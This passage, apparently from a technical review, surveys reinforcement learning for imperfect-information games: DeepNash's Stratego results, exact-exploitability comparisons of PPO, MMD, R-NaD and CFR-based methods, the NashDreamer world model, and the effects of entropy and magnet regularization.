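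DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego matches against people on the Gravon games platform in April 2022, which placed it third in both the annual and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. Because it played people only 50 times, its 84% win rate against them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%.

Perolat and colleagues say that training converges to an approximate equilibrium, but nobody knows how close it is to an exact one, because they could not compute a best response. Players on Gravon had only two weeks of ordinary matches to find weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and a co-author, had spent much longer looking for them in successive versions. His search is closer to an exploitability test, although one expert cannot search the whole game.

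Later systems have done even better in matches. *NashDreamer* credits magnetic mirror descent (MMD) with superhuman play in Stratego, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports players' impressions that a newer program, Ataraxos, makes some bluffs people consider far too risky. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Beating people in this game evidently doesn't require elaborate game theory, but the agent's exploitability is unknown.

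### A large comparison with exact exploitability

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Max Rudolph and colleagues tested whether specialized methods are needed. They noted that MMD closely resembles ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Both raise expected reward, limit the size of each update and can include a bonus for randomness. The researchers therefore hypothesized that, with proper tuning, the ordinary methods would match or beat deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, best responses or CFR.

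They first had to make the exact test practical. Most earlier papers had reported exact exploitability only for games such as Leduc poker, with 936 information states. Their program handles five much larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds:

| Game | Information states | Value to player 1 in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
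| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In the phantom and dark games, players do not see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary version but loses the turn in the abrupt one. The networks had three hidden layers of 512 units, with about half a million weights between those layers. Unlike a network for Kuhn or Leduc poker, they could not store a separate entry for every information state.

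The study compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains the policy and the value estimates in separate phases. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), ESCHER and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings with ten new seeds each, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best score in a large search is often partly due to luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

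The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and only in Dark Hex, while ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

These results contradict the common view that generic policy gradients are unsuitable for such games except as weak baselines, but they are much weaker evidence of convergence. In a check of their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues estimated exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Both games score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A tabular version of CFR that traverses the whole game reached 0.0004 and 0.001 after 512 iterations.

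The study also has limits that its researchers acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar, each rival family had only one representative, and exploitability still seemed to be falling at 10 million steps. The researchers also tuned the methods they expected to lose, so to guard against bias they took default settings from existing code and published every result. They tried training PSRO's best responses for much longer, which did not help.

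### Replies and later comparisons

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but few experiments have compared the strongest methods from the two sides. For example, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* tested new neural versions of CFR on eight games. It compared them with NFSP, two older neural versions of CFR and two of the actor-critics that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2018, but not with PPO or MMD.

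*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compared methods on a small takeover auction with about 6,655 states, using exact exploitability and five seeds. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, while a simpler deep policy gradient stalled near 0.37. PPO did well with some seeds and worse with others, and NFSP did not converge in the available time. These scores are for the average of the policies late in training, so they don't show that the last policy converges. The gap between PPG and the simpler policy gradient is larger than most differences between families of methods, which suggests that knowing a method uses policy gradients is not enough to predict how well it will perform.

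Tuning makes such rankings harder to interpret. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), also about takeover auctions, searched for good learning rates only for its policy-gradient methods, because the generic policy-gradient method was sensitive to them. It ran Deep CFR and NFSP with recommended settings, adapted to a short computing budget.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point to noise in the advantage estimates as a separate problem. PPO usually estimates an advantage by adding up temporal-difference errors over later moves. Suppose player 1 shows heads in matching pennies and player 2 then chooses at random. The true advantage of heads is 0, but the payoff after player 2's move is 1 or −1, so the estimate is also 1 or −1, even with a perfect critic. In a single-agent problem this noise tends to fade as the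 policy becomes deterministic, but equilibrium play often has to stay random, so the noise can persist.

The method uses a critic that sees both players' information and estimates a value for each action. With exact values, this critic accounts for the difference between player 2's two choices, so the estimate for heads is 0 every time. The method lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of MMD, PPG and two forms of PPO. Changing the critic, as well as improving regularization, can therefore improve these learners.

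### NashDreamer

Tomáš Holeček and Viliam Lisý designed NashDreamer to train on fewer real games. It learns a model of the game, in which the actor and critic can then train. During training, the model receives both players' actions and observations and predicts the next observations, the rewards, the legal actions and whether the game has ended. One part of the model summarizes each player's own observations and actions. That player's actor uses only this summary, so after training it can play without the opponent's information.

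The model needs both players' actions as input because it might otherwise learn the opponent's habits as if they were rules of the game. If the opponent usually shows rock, a model given only its own side's actions learns that paper usually wins, which becomes false as soon as the opponent changes. In a small test with a version of rock-paper-scissors, the prediction error of a model given only one side's actions grew during training, while the model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly.

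Holeček and Lisý combined the model with either R-NaD or MMD and compared each combination with the same algorithm without a model, using ten seeds per method. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched the final result of plain R-NaD after about a quarter of the real interactions. With MMD, the model sped up learning, but both versions ended at a similar level.

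For two larger games, they estimated exploitability with the ten exploiters per seat. The table gives the sum for both players at the end of training:

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| R-NaD with stored games | 0.499 | 1.223 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.168 | 1.169 |

The model helped one algorithm in each game and made little difference to the other. Individual runs varied a lot, but with ten runs each, both improvements exceed three standard errors. MMD used the same settings in every game, so its poor result in goofspiel may be due to a lack of tuning. The values are lower bounds, and stronger exploiters could raise them.

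In Leduc poker, the default model made learning worse because it failed to distinguish between deals. Holeček and Lisý prove that a model can fail this way even when training minimizes its loss perfectly, because the loss includes a penalty for unpredictable events. In their example with 101 equally likely chance outcomes, a correct model has a loss of 5.08, while one that ignores the outcome has a loss of at most 0.94. Reweighting the penalties largely repaired the results in Leduc, although the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

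NashDreamer inherits R-NaD's convergence guarantee only if the model reproduces the structure of the game and stays fixed while the policy learns, and R-NaD runs exactly. R-NaD's condition on the equilibria must also hold. In practice, the model keeps changing, and the policy and values are approximate. The MMD version uses a fixed uniform magnet, so even under ideal conditions it is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium.

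### Regularization, tuning or easy games?

Policy gradients may do well in these experiments because regularization stops the players from cycling, as it does in the theorems. Other possible explanations are that researchers chose better settings than before or that the games are easy.

At least one of the five games, 3×3 Dark Hex, is easy in that player 1 has a fixed strategy that always wins. Player 2 then loses whatever it does, so any policy for player 2 is part of an equilibrium. Only player 1 has to learn anything, and neither player needs to randomize, so success in this game doesn't show whether a method can avoid cycling. The other four games are better tests because their values are strictly between −1 and 1.

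The effects of tuning and regularization are hard to separate because the most important setting to tune seems to be the strength of the entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues found the best average results with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. This fits the theory, in which weak regularization allows only slow learning and strong regularization biases the result. Earlier failures of PPO may therefore have been due to too little regularization.

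However, the search covered only coefficients from about 0.006 to 0.4. A cleaner test would keep all other settings fixed and include a coefficient of zero. Theory also can't explain the whole ranking, since R-NaD has a stronger guarantee than PPO but usually did worse.

*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the explanations. It compares PPO using a gradually weakening entropy bonus, which pulls the policy towards uniform play, against PPO using a constant pull towards a moving average of its own network weights. All methods had the same tuning procedure and computing budget, and exact exploitability was averaged over 24 seeds.

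In ordinary Kuhn poker, four-card goofspiel and a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, every method reached low exploitability. Maidment and colleagues then added a forfeit action that is worse than any normal outcome. This doesn't change the equilibria, because no sensible player forfeits. But in rock-paper-scissors, where the methods had performed equally well, the moving average now did better.

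The difference was much larger in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players had to walk across a grid to choose an action and forfeited if they failed to reach one in time. The moving average converged within 2 million steps. Of the two schedules for weakening the entropy bonus, one made no progress for about 7 million steps and the other never reached low exploitability.

For example, suppose that a player loses 2 points by forfeiting and that only one in 100 possible walks reaches an action. With a uniform reference and a penalty of strength 1, each failed walk is $e^{-2}$ times as likely as a successful one, but there are 99 failed walks for each successful one, so the player forfeits about 93% of the time. At strength 0.2, the player forfeits less than 1% of the time, but the weaker penalty does less to prevent cycling.

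All methods had the same tuning budget, so better tuning probably does not explain the gap. The choice of reference policy matters, but standard benchmarks can hide this because they have few useless actions. PPO's strong results in the 2025 comparison may partly depend on having few useless actions, since the four board games in that comparison offer at most nine cells to choose from.

These results don't establish that the last policy would stay near equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues' PPO runs used a falling learning rate, as the 2018 poker experiments did, and that alone could have made the policies settle. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, Maidment and colleagues' learner kept circling near the equilibrium, and its moving average often had lower exploitability than its latest policy. Straka and colleagues also found that averaging weights consistently produced the stronger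 player in Generals.io.
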